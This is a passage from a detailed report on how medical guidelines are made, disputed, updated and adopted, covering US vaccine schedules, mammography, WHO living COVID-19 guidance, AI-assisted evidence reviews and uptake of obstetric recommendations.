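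| Finland, Norway and Sweden | All infants | Mainly hospital stays |

Before the vaccines arrived in 2006, rotavirus put 55,000 to 70,000 American children under five in hospital each year and killed 20 to 60. By 2017, vaccination had cut hospital stays for the disease by a median of 80%. The main known harm is intussusception, a bowel obstruction that usually needs hospital treatment and affects between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 20,000 vaccinated infants. Vaccinating all of the roughly 4 million babies born in a year would therefore cause 40 to 200 obstructions. When the CDC first recommended the vaccine, it estimated that vaccination would prevent 44,000 hospital stays and 13 deaths among the children born each year.

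Denmark had over a thousand hospital stays a year and about one death every five years. The Congressional Research Service says the two countries' figures aren't directly comparable because their populations differ so much in size, but the figures can be compared per head. At the United States' 2006 population of 300 million, Denmark's rates would mean over 50,000 hospital stays and about 10 deaths a year. The two countries therefore had similar rates of hospital stays, and the American death rate was two to six times as high as Denmark's, though still very low.

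Denmark left the rotavirus vaccine out because its programme exists to prevent death and lasting harm, and Danish hospitals can treat nearly every case. Its neighbours had a similar burden of disease but thought that preventing hospital stays was reason enough to vaccinate. This is a disagreement about values, and an American panel could reasonably have debated it, but the health department did not. It wrote little about rotavirus in American children in its assessment and did not weigh the vaccine's benefits against its harms. It treated other countries' disagreement as a reason to weaken the recommendation, without asking whether those countries' reasons applied in the United States.

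On rotavirus, the two sides disagree less about the evidence than about whether officials may change a recommendation without this kind of analysis or without the committee. They do disagree about the evidence on autism. In November 2025, Kennedy had the CDC remove its statement that vaccines do not cause autism, and GIH notes that the agency gave no new evidence for the change. Studies of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine have found no association with autism.

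### What doctors, states, insurers and parents did

By 20 January 2026, 28 states (counting Washington, D.C.) had announced they would follow the AAP's guidance. Others planned to adopt parts of the federal schedule, and some considered requiring doctors to use it. State legislators introduced more than 400 vaccine bills in 2026, but only nine became law and no state abolished its childhood vaccine requirements, according to CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy*.

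*Pediatricians and health officials are sidestepping Trump's CDC on vaccine advice* (Brown, 2026), an NPR report, describes how some paediatricians now send parents to websites other than the CDC's, including their own. Pharmacists have less freedom, because in some states their authority to vaccinate refers to the committee's recommendations. The committee had not voted on flu shots for the new season, which CIDRAP said left a technical gap in pharmacists' authority to give them and another in Medicaid's coverage of adults.

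Insurers have mostly kept paying for vaccines. Their trade association, AHIP, renewed its members' commitment to cover flu shots for the season. Medicare has to cover them by law, and Vaccines for Children still operates under a committee resolution from October 2024. These arrangements reduced the effect of the split, but insurers could withdraw their commitment because it is voluntary.

It is too early to know how much the rival schedules have changed what parents do. In one poll, 86% of parents who identified with Kennedy's "Make America Healthy Again" movement said the MMR vaccine was important to their families and communities. The poll measured opinions of a vaccine both sides recommend, so it doesn't show how many children were vaccinated. *Trump, RFK Jr. Double Down on Rejected Anti-Vax Agenda*, a newsletter from the campaign group Protect Our Care, quotes a Reuters report that vaccination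 of young children in Michigan "dropped sharply" during the administration's first year. Most of that year came before the January schedule, so the schedule can't explain the drop, although the public quarrel may have contributed.

Surveys show that the new wording confuses people. Shared decision-making means making a decision with a health professional, but nearly half of respondents thought it meant they could choose whether to talk to one.

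### When should mammograms start?

American medical bodies have also disagreed for years about when women at average risk should start having mammograms, but nobody there disputed who was entitled to give advice. The bodies were reading much the same trials, most of which began between the 1960s and the 1990s.

| Body | 2012 | 2017 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Preventive Services Task Force | Individual choice in the forties; every two years from 50 | No change | Every two years from 40 |
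| American Cancer Society | Every year from 40 | Every year from 45, with the option to start at 40; every two years from 55 | No change |
| American College of Radiology | Every year from 40 | No change | No change |
| American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists | Every year from 40 | Offer from 40, start by 50 | Every one or two years from 40 |

According to estimates in the evidence review for the Task Force's 2016 advice, screening 10,000 women for ten years prevents about 3 deaths from breast cancer among women in their forties, 8 among those in their fifties and 21 among those in their sixties. In a single round of screening, about 1,200 of every 10,000 women in their forties get a false alarm. Some women also get treatment for a cancer that would never have harmed them. The Task Force thought the net benefit for women in their forties was small enough to leave the choice to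 each woman. The radiologists, who read the scans for a living, gave more weight to the deaths prevented and less to the false alarms.

The cancer society considered women in their early and late forties separately. A woman's chance of developing breast cancer over the next five years is about 0.6% in her early forties, 0.9% in her late forties and 1.1% in her early fifties. The society thought the risk in the late forties was close enough to the risk in the early fifties to justify starting screening at 45.

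In 2024 the Task Force lowered its starting age for breast cancer screening to 40, though no new trial had settled the question. Breast cancer had become more common in women in their forties, and Black women were still about 40% more likely to die of it than white women. The Task Force estimated from models that starting at 40 instead of 50 would prevent 1.3 more deaths per 1,000 women over a lifetime of screening, and 1.8 more per 1,000 among Black women. The main bodies now agree that screening should at least be available from age 40, but disagree about whether to screen every year or every two years. The dispute had little effect on insurance, because Congress told insurers to disregard the Task Force's 2009 advice on coverage.

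### Choosing between rival recommendations

The mammography dispute is easier for doctors to handle than the vaccine dispute because the bodies involved published their estimates along with their advice. A 42-year-old woman who fears a false alarm more than a small added risk of dying can see which recommendation suits her. The January vaccine schedule gave doctors much less information. It left out the clinical notes found in earlier schedules, and the CDC published no guidance on how to discuss the vaccines it had moved to shared decision-making.

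Lists of who recommends what are only a partial substitute. *Clinical Guidance on Immunization*, from the Council of Medical Specialty Societies (CMSS), has tables with a dot wherever a society has issued guidance on a vaccine. But a dot can mean that the society recommends the vaccine or advises against it, so a doctor still has to open each document. A table of benefits and harms that every organization agreed to use would be more helpful, because any remaining disagreement would be about how to weigh them. The Congressional Research Service drew up a table of this kind for rotavirus, though it warns that it did not do a systematic review.

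Joint panels can go further and produce one recommendation, as the government and the societies did for 30 years. They work when members disagree about how much a false alarm or a hospital stay matters, but probably not while one side regards the other's experts as unqualified. In that case, a doctor has to check separately what the evidence supports, what state law allows and what the insurer will pay for.

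Families also have little time to decide about the rotavirus vaccine, because infants need their first dose before they are 15 weeks old. If a doctor tells parents only that the experts disagree, the baby may be too old for the vaccine by the next visit.

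## COVID-19 and guidelines that are updated continuously

A recommendation that was right when a panel wrote it can become wrong as new trial results come out. Reviews can go years without an update. Cochrane's review of exercise for chronic fatigue, for example, includes no evidence later than May 2014. COVID-19 made the problem more urgent, because researchers registered thousands of trials of possible treatments while the virus kept changing. The World Health Organization (WHO) responded with a guideline on COVID-19 drugs that it revised 13 times between September 2020 and November 2023.

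### How quickly reviews and guidelines age

*How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) followed 100 meta-analyses published between 1995 and 2005 on drugs, devices and procedures. A review counted as out of date if new trials changed the statistical significance of a main result or changed the size of an effect by at least half. New information about harm or a substantially different verdict on whether the treatment worked also counted.

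By these criteria, 57 of the reviews went out of date, and the median review lasted 5.5 years. But 23 lasted less than two years, and seven were already out of date when they were published. Reviews of heart and circulation treatments went out of date about 2.7 times as fast as the others, and reviews whose trials had conflicting results went out of date about twice as fast.

Some of this ageing happened before publication. Within a year of publication, 15% of the reviews were out of date, but only 4% were out of date within a year of the last search for trials. A doctor should therefore check the date of the search, which can be much earlier than the date of publication.

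The criteria are sensitive to small changes in the evidence. If a confidence interval stops just short of "no effect", one small trial can shift it to include "no effect" without changing what a sensible doctor would do. Shojania and colleagues also made their judgements without specialists in each subject.

In an earlier study, *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines*, Shekelle and colleagues (2001) did consult specialists. They searched for new evidence on 17 US government guidelines and surveyed the 170 members of the original panels, of whom 71% replied. They estimated that a tenth of such guidelines are out of date after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years, and advised checking every guideline every three years. The full report, *Current Validity of AHRQ Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2002), recommends withdrawing seven of the 17, including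 those on depression, heart failure and unstable angina, because new evidence had undermined a key recommendation in each or called for a new one. The two guidelines on pressure ulcers were still valid.

COVID-19 advice changed much faster. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, tracked 1,182 recommendations that NICE, the English guideline body, issued during the pandemic. The median recommendation lasted 739 days, but the median for drug treatments was only 335. They counted a recommendation as ended whenever NICE changed its text, even if only to repair a link or reword a sentence. Of the recommendations, 1,074 came from committee consensus rather than a body of studies. The median for treatment recommendations based on quantitative evidence was 205 days.

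A fixed timetable for updates would therefore be far too slow for a new antiviral and wasteful for pressure ulcers. *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* reports that 63% of Cochrane's 8,141 reviews of treatments had never been updated, although some of these were too recent to need it. Among those that had been updated, the median wait was 57 months.

### How the WHO guideline worked

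A living guideline is one whose authors monitor the evidence continuously and change a recommendation when the evidence changes, without waiting to revise the whole document. *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* (Agarwal, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) describes how the WHO did this.

Review teams coordinated by MAGIC, the Norwegian foundation behind the MAGICapp platform, kept two large meta-analyses up to date, one on drugs and one on antibody and cell treatments. A standing WHO committee decided when there was enough new evidence to convene the guideline panel. It also considered whether more results were expected soon, so that the panel would not meet just before a large trial reported.

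Most trials of COVID-19 drugs compared a drug with a placebo or standard care rather than another drug, so the teams used network meta-analysis, which estimates how two drugs compare using a treatment that both have been tested against. If drug A has a risk ratio of 0.5 for hospital admission against placebo, and drug B has a risk ratio of 0.8, the indirect risk ratio for A against B is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63.

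This estimate is less certain than either of the results behind it, because their variances add. If each log risk ratio has a standard error of 0.2, the indirect one has a standard error of √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28. Its 95% interval then runs from 0.36 to 1.09, so drug A may be no better than drug B, although it is clearly better than the placebo (0.34 to 0.74). The method also assumes that the two sets of trials enrolled similar patients, which is doubtful if one set finished before vaccines arrived and the other started afterwards.

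The WHO panel had moderate certainty that nirmatrelvir with ritonavir, sold as Paxlovid, prevents more hospital admissions than molnupiravir, another antiviral pill. It had only low certainty about how Paxlovid compares with remdesivir.

The panel included doctors, methodologists, an ethicist and people who had had COVID-19. WHO staff collected declarations of interest and reported no conflicts among the panel, its chairs or the review teams. The chairs could not vote, and the panel aimed for consensus.

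The panel also had to decide how large a benefit patients would care about. *Therapeutics for COVID-19*, by Agarwal, Agoritsas and colleagues, reports that the panel had no data on this, so the WHO polled its members. For patients who were not severely ill, the panel first set the threshold at 6 fewer hospital admissions per 100 patients. In November 2023 it lowered the threshold to 1.5, because serious outcomes had become rarer, the drugs were easier to get and doctors knew more about their safety.

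By then the panel put the risk of admission at 6% for people with weakened immune systems, 3% for groups such as the over-65s, and 0.5% for most others. A drug could meet the new threshold by preventing a quarter of admissions in the first group or half in the second, but even preventing every admission in the third would fall short. Under the old threshold, a drug would have had to prevent every admission in the first group to qualify. Much of the new advice in 2023 therefore came from changes in the panel's estimates of risk and its view of what matters to patients, rather than from new drug trials.

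After each meeting the WHO published the full guideline on MAGICapp and as a PDF, and *The BMJ* published a summary. (The journal stopped after the fourteenth version, but WHO's *Therapeutics and COVID-19* (2025) continues the series.)

### Remdesivir and sotrovimab

Remdesivir is an antiviral drug given by infusion. On 15 October 2020 the WHO released the results of its own large trial, SOLIDARITY, as a preprint, before peer review. It published advice against the drug 36 days later, in *Update to living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* (2020). By contrast, European cardiologists took more than six years to change their advice on beta-blockers after POISE. The WHO had an advantage because it was running the trial and could prepare for the results.

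The panel later changed its mind for some patients.

| Date | WHO advice on remdesivir |
|---|---|
| 20 November 2020 | Conditional recommendation against use, however ill the patient |
| 22 April 2022 | Conditional recommendation for patients who are not severely ill but have the highest risk of hospital admission |
| 16 September 2022 | Conditional recommendation for severe illness; conditional recommendation against in critical illness |
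| 10 November 2023 | For patients who are not severely ill, conditional recommendation against at moderate risk and strong recommendation against at low risk |

The reversal in April 2022 followed new trials in which remdesivir reduced hospital admissions. The split between severe and critical illness is less well supported, because it depends on a subgroup difference that the panel rated as only moderately credible, and the evidence that the drug saves lives in severe illness is of low certainty. If that evidence is right, doctors who followed the 2020 advice withheld a useful drug from some patients for nearly two years. The first recommendation was up to date when the panel made it, but the evidence was incomplete. The panel had at least made it conditional, which left doctors some room to disagree.

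The recommendation on sotrovimab, an antibody treatment, changed for a different reason. The WHO recommended the drug in January 2022, but by January 2023 its panel was strongly advising against it. The virus had changed, and laboratory tests showed that the antibody no longer neutralised the circulating variants well enough. No trial had contradicted the earlier ones, so a team that searched only for new trials would have missed the problem.

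The panel accepted laboratory evidence as a reason to drop a drug but not to adopt one. An antibody that cannot neutralise the virus is very unlikely to help a patient, but one that does may still fail in practice, as the heart-rhythm drug encainide did.

Even this guideline was not continuously up to date. Almost ten months passed between the thirteenth and fourteenth versions. In March 2021 the panel advised using ivermectin, a cheap drug against parasites, only in clinical trials. It then waited for better evidence until November 2023, when it recommended outright against the drug for patients who were not severely ill.

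### The work involved, and who repeated it

The fourteenth version of the WHO guideline lists 85 authors. Australia's equivalent needed a consortium of 32 health professional organisations and money from national and state governments and philanthropists (*The Australian living guidelines for the clinical care of people with COVID-19*). Its staff searched for new studies every day and made more than 130 updates in three years (White, Turner and colleagues, 2024, *Living methods for living guidelines*). They could publish new advice within days of a major trial (*Care for adults with COVID‐19*).

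In a more ordinary case, Lin, Di and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, had specialists update one question from a NICE guideline, on which artificial lenses to offer after cataract surgery. The specialists spent 33 hours screening titles and abstracts, 21 hours reading full papers, 76 hours extracting and pooling data, and 8 hours rating the evidence. An eight-member committee then took three days to write the recommendation.

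During the pandemic, the WHO, NICE and the Australian consortium each ran a living guideline on the same drugs, although NICE saved time by reusing other organisations' data. *The BMJ*'s page for *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* lists at least three separate meta-analyses covering remdesivir among the articles that cite it. Some repetition is useful as a check, but the same few specialists could have spent the time on questions nobody was reviewing.

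Speed also made it easier to publish a bad review. Most COVID-19 trials were small and of uneven quality. For ivermectin in severe illness, the pooled result and its confidence interval appeared to show fewer deaths. The WHO panel rated that evidence as very low certainty because the trials were at serious risk of bias and the estimate was very imprecise. Reviewers who pooled the same trials without appraising them would have concluded that ivermectin reduces deaths.

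### Rapid reviews, scoping reviews and gap maps

Reviewers who cannot spend months on a question, or who expect to find few studies, have other formats to choose from.

| Format | Question it can answer | What reviewers usually leave out | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid review | Does the treatment seem to work, judging by the studies found quickly? | Some databases and languages, a second screener, part of the appraisal | Whether a missed study would change the answer |
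| Scoping review | What kinds of research exist, and how do researchers define the subject? | Pooling and often appraisal | Whether a treatment works |
| Evidence gap map | Which treatments have studies on which outcomes? | Pooling and sometimes appraisal | Whether a treatment works, or whether an empty cell is worth filling |

The best-measured shortcut in a rapid review is having one person screen the abstracts instead of two. In a randomised trial cited in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025), a single screener had a 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study.

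How much this matters depends on which study the screener misses. In the made-up example of the fracture tablet, dropping any one of the three trials moves the pooled risk ratio from 0.74 to somewhere between 0.67 and 0.76, and the interval still excludes 1. But a review of beta-blockers that missed POISE would have found no sign of extra deaths. A large trial in a famous journal is hard to miss, so the risk is greater in subjects where all the studies are small and obscure. A rapid review is reasonable when a hospital needs an answer this week and can revise its decision later.

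An evidence gap map is a grid that shows where studies exist, with treatments down the side and outcomes along the top. On a map of COVID-19 drugs in 2023, the cell for VV116, a Chinese antiviral, and hospital admission would have been empty, because the only trial in the WHO's review had no data on admissions. A funder could use that gap to help decide what to study next. The cell for ivermectin and deaths would have contained several trials, but the evidence was very weak, and a careless reader might have thought the question was settled. Map-makers can reduce this risk by marking the quality of the studies in each cell, though this takes longer.

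### What AI can do for a review

Since 2016, Cochrane has used machine learning to pick out randomised trials. Newer language models can also write search strategies, screen papers, extract numbers and rate evidence. In November 2025, Cochrane published a joint position on these tools with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which also produce reviews.

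Under this policy, authors may use AI if they can show that it will not make the review less rigorous or reliable. They have to keep a human in charge and report whenever AI makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible or how certain the evidence is. They remain responsible for mistakes. Flemyng and colleagues also ask developers to publish tests of their tools, including the tools' weaknesses.

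The policy does not set an acceptable error rate, and Cochrane says there is no consensus on one, so authors have to decide for themselves what is good enough. A person screening alone misses about one relevant study in eight, so it would be unreasonable to demand perfection from AI. Flemyng and colleagues suggest that AI could act as the second screener in a rapid review.

Lin and colleagues built GUIDE, a system that also drafts the recommendation. Two AI agents carry out the main tasks in parallel, and a third program calls in an expert when their results differ. Experts also approve the question and protocol at the start and make the final decision on the recommendation. The researchers tested GUIDE on 12 questions from NICE's eye disease guidelines, then removed the experts and the cross-checks to see how a single agent performed.

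| Measure | With experts and cross-checks | One agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Studies in NICE's review that the system also included | 89% | 80% |
| Included studies that were also in NICE's review | 85% | 66% |
| Data extracted correctly | 98% | 85% |
| Agreement with NICE on risk of bias | 83% | 70% |
| Agreement with NICE on certainty of evidence | 86% | 69% |
| Recommendations exactly consistent with NICE's | 83% | 50% |

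With experts, a question took an average of 162 minutes, including 47 minutes of human work. After screening abstracts, the system still had 94% of the studies NICE had used. A person screening alone would be expected to lose about twice as many at that stage. The single agent often overlooked missing information. If a paper mentioned "sealed" envelopes, for example, the agent tended to treat the allocation as properly hidden, whereas an expert would have asked for the details. Newer models have far surpassed GPT-4.1, the April 2025 model the agent ran on, so the second column probably understates what a current system could do without help.

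Accuracy in extracting data fell to 81% on 20 questions from other specialties. Most of the errors were missing numbers. The cross-check alerts an expert only when the two agents' outputs differ, so it misses any number that both leave out.

NICE's older guidelines could have been in the models' training data. Lin and colleagues therefore added six questions from guidelines published between April 2025 and March 2026. GUIDE included 88% of the relevant studies, and all of its recommendations pointed in the same direction as NICE's.

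Their most striking result is the update on cataract lenses, which GUIDE and two specialists finished in 192 minutes, including 65 minutes of the specialists' time. The team working by hand took 23 days. Both teams replaced NICE's 2017 advice against multifocal lenses with advice to consider them. Fifteen outside eye specialists rated the versions without knowing their origin, and 10 agreed with GUIDE's, 11 with the other team's, and only 2 with the original.

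The comparison somewhat overstates GUIDE's advantage. The 23 days are calendar time, and they include the three days the eight-person committee spent on its recommendation. GUIDE replaced most of that committee with AI agents, one of which played a patient. A simulated patient can't report what it is like to live with glare from a new lens, and 15 raters are too few to show that the two recommendations are equally good. The specialists also had to fix the search, which first returned 9,740 records, and add costs to the list of outcomes because the system had left them out. But GUIDE did cut the work of screening, extraction and rating from 138 hours by hand to less than three.

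These hours make living guidelines expensive, and cutting them would let organisations keep many more reviews current. Cochrane cancelled its update on chronic fatigue partly because it lacked the resources, an obstacle that AI tools could reduce.

Other delays would remain. NICE already took only 29 days on average to publish a COVID-19 update after deciding one was needed, and some of that time went on meetings and approval. Cochrane's editors still take months to publish a finished manuscript. Nobody could have given firm advice on ivermectin before the better trials reported. European cardiologists knew by the end of 2011 that they could not trust some of the data behind their beta-blocker advice, so a faster search would not have helped them.

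## Two obstetric guidelines and what it took to change practice

A correct, up-to-date recommendation helps patients only if doctors act on it. Researchers have tracked how far doctors followed two recommendations on childbirth. In Canada, obstetricians read and agreed with a statement in favour of fewer caesarean sections, but their practice barely changed. In the United States, steroid treatment before premature birth became far more common in the year after a national panel endorsed it, although by then the first trial was 22 years old.

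### Canada's advice on caesareans

In 1986, when caesarean rates in Ontario were rising, a national consensus statement recommended fewer caesareans. Part of the advice concerned women who had had one before. Obstetricians usually operated on them again, though many can safely give birth vaginally.

Jonathan Lomas, a health policy researcher at McMaster University, led a team that surveyed Ontario's hospitals and obstetricians before and after the statement came out. The team also obtained hospital discharge records, which showed what the doctors had actually done. It published its results in 1989.

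| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Obstetricians who knew of the statement | 87% to 94% |
| Obstetricians who agreed with it | 82.5% to 85% |
| Correct answers to questions about its content | 67% |
| Obstetricians and hospitals that reported changing their practice because of it | One third |
| Caesarean rate that obstetricians reported for women with an earlier caesarean | Fell from 72.2% to 61.1% |
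| Caesarean rates in hospital records | 15% to 49% higher than obstetricians reported, and close to the earlier upward trend |

Hospital records showed that the obstetricians had underestimated how often they operated. The survey alone would have made the statement look like a success, because a third of them reported a change and the rate they gave for repeat caesareans fell by 11 percentage points. Their views had matched the advice even before the statement appeared, so the problem was not a lack of persuasion.

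The researchers then ran a randomised trial of two more active methods, with 76 doctors at 16 community hospitals. One group received audit and feedback, in which someone reviews a doctor's own cases and reports how they compare with the guideline. Another group learned about the guideline from a local opinion leader, and a control group received neither method. *Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) defines such leaders as people whom others see as credible and trustworthy, and who spread good evidence through, for example, informal one-to-one teaching.

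After two years, the rate at which eligible patients attempted a vaginal birth was 46% higher among doctors with an opinion leader than in the control group, and the rate of vaginal births was 85% higher. Their patients also spent less time in hospital, with no sign of harm. Audit and feedback made no difference to either rate. These increases are relative, so they look largest where few women had been giving birth vaginally. With only 16 hospitals split among three groups, a few unusually persuasive leaders could account for much of the result.

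### Steroids before premature birth

In the 1960s Graham Liggins, an obstetrician in Auckland, was studying what sets off labour in sheep. Lambs born very early normally die because their lungs don't inflate, but Liggins noticed that those given a steroid before birth could breathe. Most premature babies who died at the time had a similar problem, called respiratory distress syndrome.

Liggins and Ross Howie, who looked after newborns at the same hospital, started a placebo-controlled trial in 1969. *A history* (Harding and Crowther, 2019) gives the first results, from 282 women. In the steroid group, 3% of babies died soon after birth, compared with 15% in the placebo group, and 9% had respiratory distress syndrome, compared with 26%. *The Lancet* rejected Liggins and Howie's paper because it "lacked general interest", and another journal published it in 1972.

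More trials followed, and nearly all favoured steroids. Patricia Crowley, an Irish obstetrician, led a review of four of them in 1981. By 1989 her review covered 12 trials and showed that steroids roughly halved babies' risk of death. In 1992 Cochrane's founders put seven of the trials into its logo, with a horizontal line for each result and a diamond for the pooled estimate. Iain Chalmers, who commissioned the logo, said that "tens of thousands of babies had suffered and died unnecessarily" because nobody had assembled the evidence in a systematic review.

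That explanation is incomplete, because Crowley had already assembled much of the evidence. In the early 1990s, a decade after her first review, only 10% to 20% of eligible women in Britain and the United States were receiving steroids. In Australia and New Zealand, most eligible women were already receiving them in the 1980s. Doctors everywhere had the same published evidence, but those in Auckland could also talk to Liggins and Howie, who may have served as opinion leaders for the region.

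American obstetricians worried that steroids might cause the child long-term harm, and about the risks for women with high blood pressure or broken waters, according to OBG Management (2002), a magazine for obstetricians. It also lists the profession's general conservatism as an obstacle. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) held a consensus conference in early 1994 to address these doubts. The panel's statement, NIH's *Effect of Corticosteroids for Fetal Maturation on Perinatal Outcomes* (1994), cites a meta-analysis of 15 trials with an odds ratio for newborn death of 0.6 (interval 0.5 to 0.8). It also reports that children followed up to the age of 12 had developed normally. The panel recommended steroids, with few exceptions, for women likely to give birth between 24 and 34 weeks of pregnancy, and concluded that the treatment saves lives and money.

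### What publication achieved, and what a year of effort added

Laura Leviton and colleagues tested how much extra effort it took to get doctors to follow the conference's advice. Their trial, *Methods to encourage the use of antenatal corticosteroid therapy for fetal maturation* (1999), randomly assigned 27 specialist hospitals to two groups. In 14 of the hospitals, doctors received the recommendations in the usual way, through publication and an endorsement from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists. This is called passive dissemination, publishing or mailing guidance without further effort to change what practitioners do.

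The other 13 hospitals had the same publicity plus a year-long programme led by an influential doctor and a nurse. The two of them organised lectures and discussions of sample cases, put reminders in patients' charts, monitored how often doctors gave steroids and reported the figures back.

| Hospitals | Eligible women given steroids, year before | Year after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication and endorsement only | 33.0% | 57.6% | 24.6 points |
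| Publication, endorsement and the active programme | 32.9% | 68.3% | 35.4 points |

The randomised comparison shows that the programme added about 11 percentage points, but not which part of it mattered, because every hospital in that group received the whole programme.

The larger rise of 24.6 points in the other hospitals may not all be due to the NIH statement, because every hospital was exposed to it and the trial had no group that went without. Steroid use may already have been rising. NIH put it at 12% to 18% among mothers of very small babies, while the hospitals in the trial started at 33%. These figures cover different women and hospitals, so they don't establish a trend, and a single average for the year before can't rule one out. The Ontario researchers had records of earlier caesarean rates, so they could see that the rate had barely departed from its previous course.

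Even so, passive dissemination probably did more for steroids than for caesareans. American doctors held back partly because they doubted that steroids were safe and effective, and a panel could answer those doubts with trial results. Ontario's obstetricians already agreed with the advice, so restating it gave them no new reason to change. Steroids were also easier to adopt, because a doctor can order a course of injections in a minute, while supporting a vaginal birth after a caesarean can mean waiting all night with an operating team on call. An endorsement from the obstetricians' own college may also have made withholding steroids harder to defend in court than giving them.

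### The usual effect of printed guidance and feedback

A document would not usually produce a rise of 25 points. Cochrane's *Printed educational materials for healthcare professional practice and patient health* covers 84 studies of printed guidance, most of which compared it with doing nothing. In the randomised trials, the median gain in recommended practice was 4 percentage points, and the middle half of the results lay between 1 and 9. The reviewers had moderate certainty in this finding, though half of the randomised trials were at risk of bias in how they formed their groups.

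The same review found that printed materials probably make little or no difference to patients' health, but a benefit could be too small for most trials to detect. For example, if a treatment saves one patient in 25, and a leaflet gets it to 4 more patients in every 100, the leaflet prevents one death for every 625 patients. It may still be worth sending, because posting or emailing it to every doctor in a country costs very little.

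Audit and feedback does somewhat better on average. The current edition of Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (2026) includes 292 randomised studies from searches up to June 2020. In the 177 studies that the reviewers could pool, feedback raised recommended practice by a mean of 6.2 points (interval 4.1 to 8.2). The median was only 2.7 points, and a quarter of the results showed no gain or a loss. The two summaries weight the studies differently, and a few very successful programmes can pull the mean well above the median. A hospital that sets up an ordinary feedback scheme will therefore probably gain less than 6 points.

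Researchers have been slow to find out what makes the successful programmes work. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* (Ivers, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2014) showed that the estimated benefit of feedback had been stable since 2003, after 30 trials, but investigators went on comparing feedback with no feedback. In nearly half of the 62 trials reviewed, doctors received feedback only once, and in 61% it came without a target or a plan for improvement. Ivers and colleagues questioned whether it was still ethical to spend money and patients' time on such trials.

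The advice on designing feedback also rests on weak comparisons. In the 2014 analysis, feedback worked better when doctors received it repeatedly, but in the 2026 review, which Ivers also led, repeated feedback was associated with smaller gains. Both findings come from comparing different trials, and the trials that repeated their feedback may have differed in many other ways, such as targeting habits that were harder to change. The evidence for using a respected colleague is more consistent. It was associated with larger gains in both analyses, and the Ontario trial tested opinion leaders directly, by randomisation.

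### Why doctors who agree do not change

Lomas (1993) argued in *Retailing Research* that guideline writers wrongly assumed that having the right information is enough to make a doctor act on it. By 1991 the American Medical Association listed more than 1,200 practice guidelines and was adding over 300 a year, although few evaluations had found much effect on practice. Lomas compared the doctor to a customer and the guideline to one product among many, and pointed out that drug companies had understood this for years.

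Poor recall is the easiest of these obstacles to measure. Ontario's obstetricians got a third of the questions about the statement wrong. They also misjudged their own caesarean rates, so many had no reason to think they needed to change. Feedback, which should have corrected that mistake, had no effect in the Ontario trial, so the mistake was probably not what held most of them back.

Habit and workload both favoured another caesarean. Repeat operations were routine, and a doctor needed a reason to do something else with each patient. Lomas reports that family doctors were leaving obstetrics and that specialists already objected to the growing number of low-risk births they had to attend. A planned caesarean takes about an hour on a day the doctor chooses, while following the statement meant longer and less predictable work.

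The financial arrangements did nothing to offset this. Canada's provinces paid most doctors' fees, but even under public pressure over caesareans they avoided imposing financial penalties and left the matter largely to committees in which doctors had a strong say. Doctors also received bulletins from the association that defended them against malpractice claims, and anecdotal evidence suggests these bulletins had considerable influence. Fear of being sued if waiting goes badly can deter doctors from following a guideline that asks them to wait.

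Lack of prompts matters most when time is short. A woman in premature labour may give birth within hours, and steroids work best when they have had at least a day to act. A doctor who read the NIH statement in May and meets such a patient at three in the morning in November has to remember it then. The reminders in the charts of Leviton's 13 active hospitals dealt with exactly this problem. (Later electronic systems built on the same idea.)

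None of these studies measured the obstacles separately, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Lomas also allowed for the possibility that doctors sometimes ignore a guideline because they correctly judge that it would not help their patients. Low compliance is a failure only if the advice suits the place where the doctor works.

### When promoting a good treatment did harm

Once American doctors accepted steroids, some began giving women repeated courses, although the NIH panel had noted that nobody knew the benefits or risks of repeating the treatment after a week. Harding and Crowther describe this practice and the reports that appeared of babies who had died. Ten later trials found that repeated courses reduce breathing problems but make babies slightly smaller at birth.

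More serious trouble came when health organisations promoted steroids in poorer countries. In *Should the Cochrane logo be accompanied by a health warning?*, Chalmers recalls that a UN commission and the charity Save the Children recommended rapidly expanding steroid use worldwide in 2012 and 2013. A large trial of such an expansion, the Antenatal Corticosteroids Trial (ACT), was already running in rural and semi-urban parts of Argentina, Guatemala, India, Kenya, Pakistan and Zambia. Fernando Althabe and colleagues randomly assigned whole areas to standard care or to a programme that helped health workers at every level identify women at risk of premature birth and give them steroids.

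Many women in these areas didn't know exactly how far along their pregnancies were, so the researchers used birthweight below the 5th percentile as a stand-in for premature birth.

| Outcome | Programme areas | Standard care | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steroid use among mothers of the smallest babies | 45% | 10% | – |
| Deaths within 28 days, smallest babies | 225 per 1,000 | 232 per 1,000 | 0.96 (0.87 to 1.06) |
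| Deaths within 28 days, all babies | 27.4 per 1,000 | 23.9 per 1,000 | 1.12 (1.02 to 1.22) |
| Suspected infection, all mothers | 3% | 2% | 1.45 (1.33 to 1.58) |

(The last ratio is an odds ratio, and the two above it are risk ratios.)

The programme succeeded in changing practice, raising steroid use by 35 percentage points, about three times what Leviton's active programme added. But the smallest babies did not clearly benefit, and across all births there were 3.5 extra newborn deaths for every 1,000 women living in a programme area, whether or not they received the drug. Stillbirths rose too, by 11%, according to *Antenatal Corticosteroids for Improving Preterm Newborn Survival in Low-Resource Countries*, a set of slides by the WHO ACTION Trials Collaborators.

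The most likely explanation is that most of the treated women did not need steroids. Only 16% of the babies exposed to the drug were among the smallest, so the rest were exposed to its risks with little to gain. Many of the women also lived where infection was common and hospitals could do little for a sick newborn. The trials behind Cochrane's logo had mostly taken place in well-equipped hospitals, so reviewers using GRADE would rate their evidence down for indirectness for places like these.

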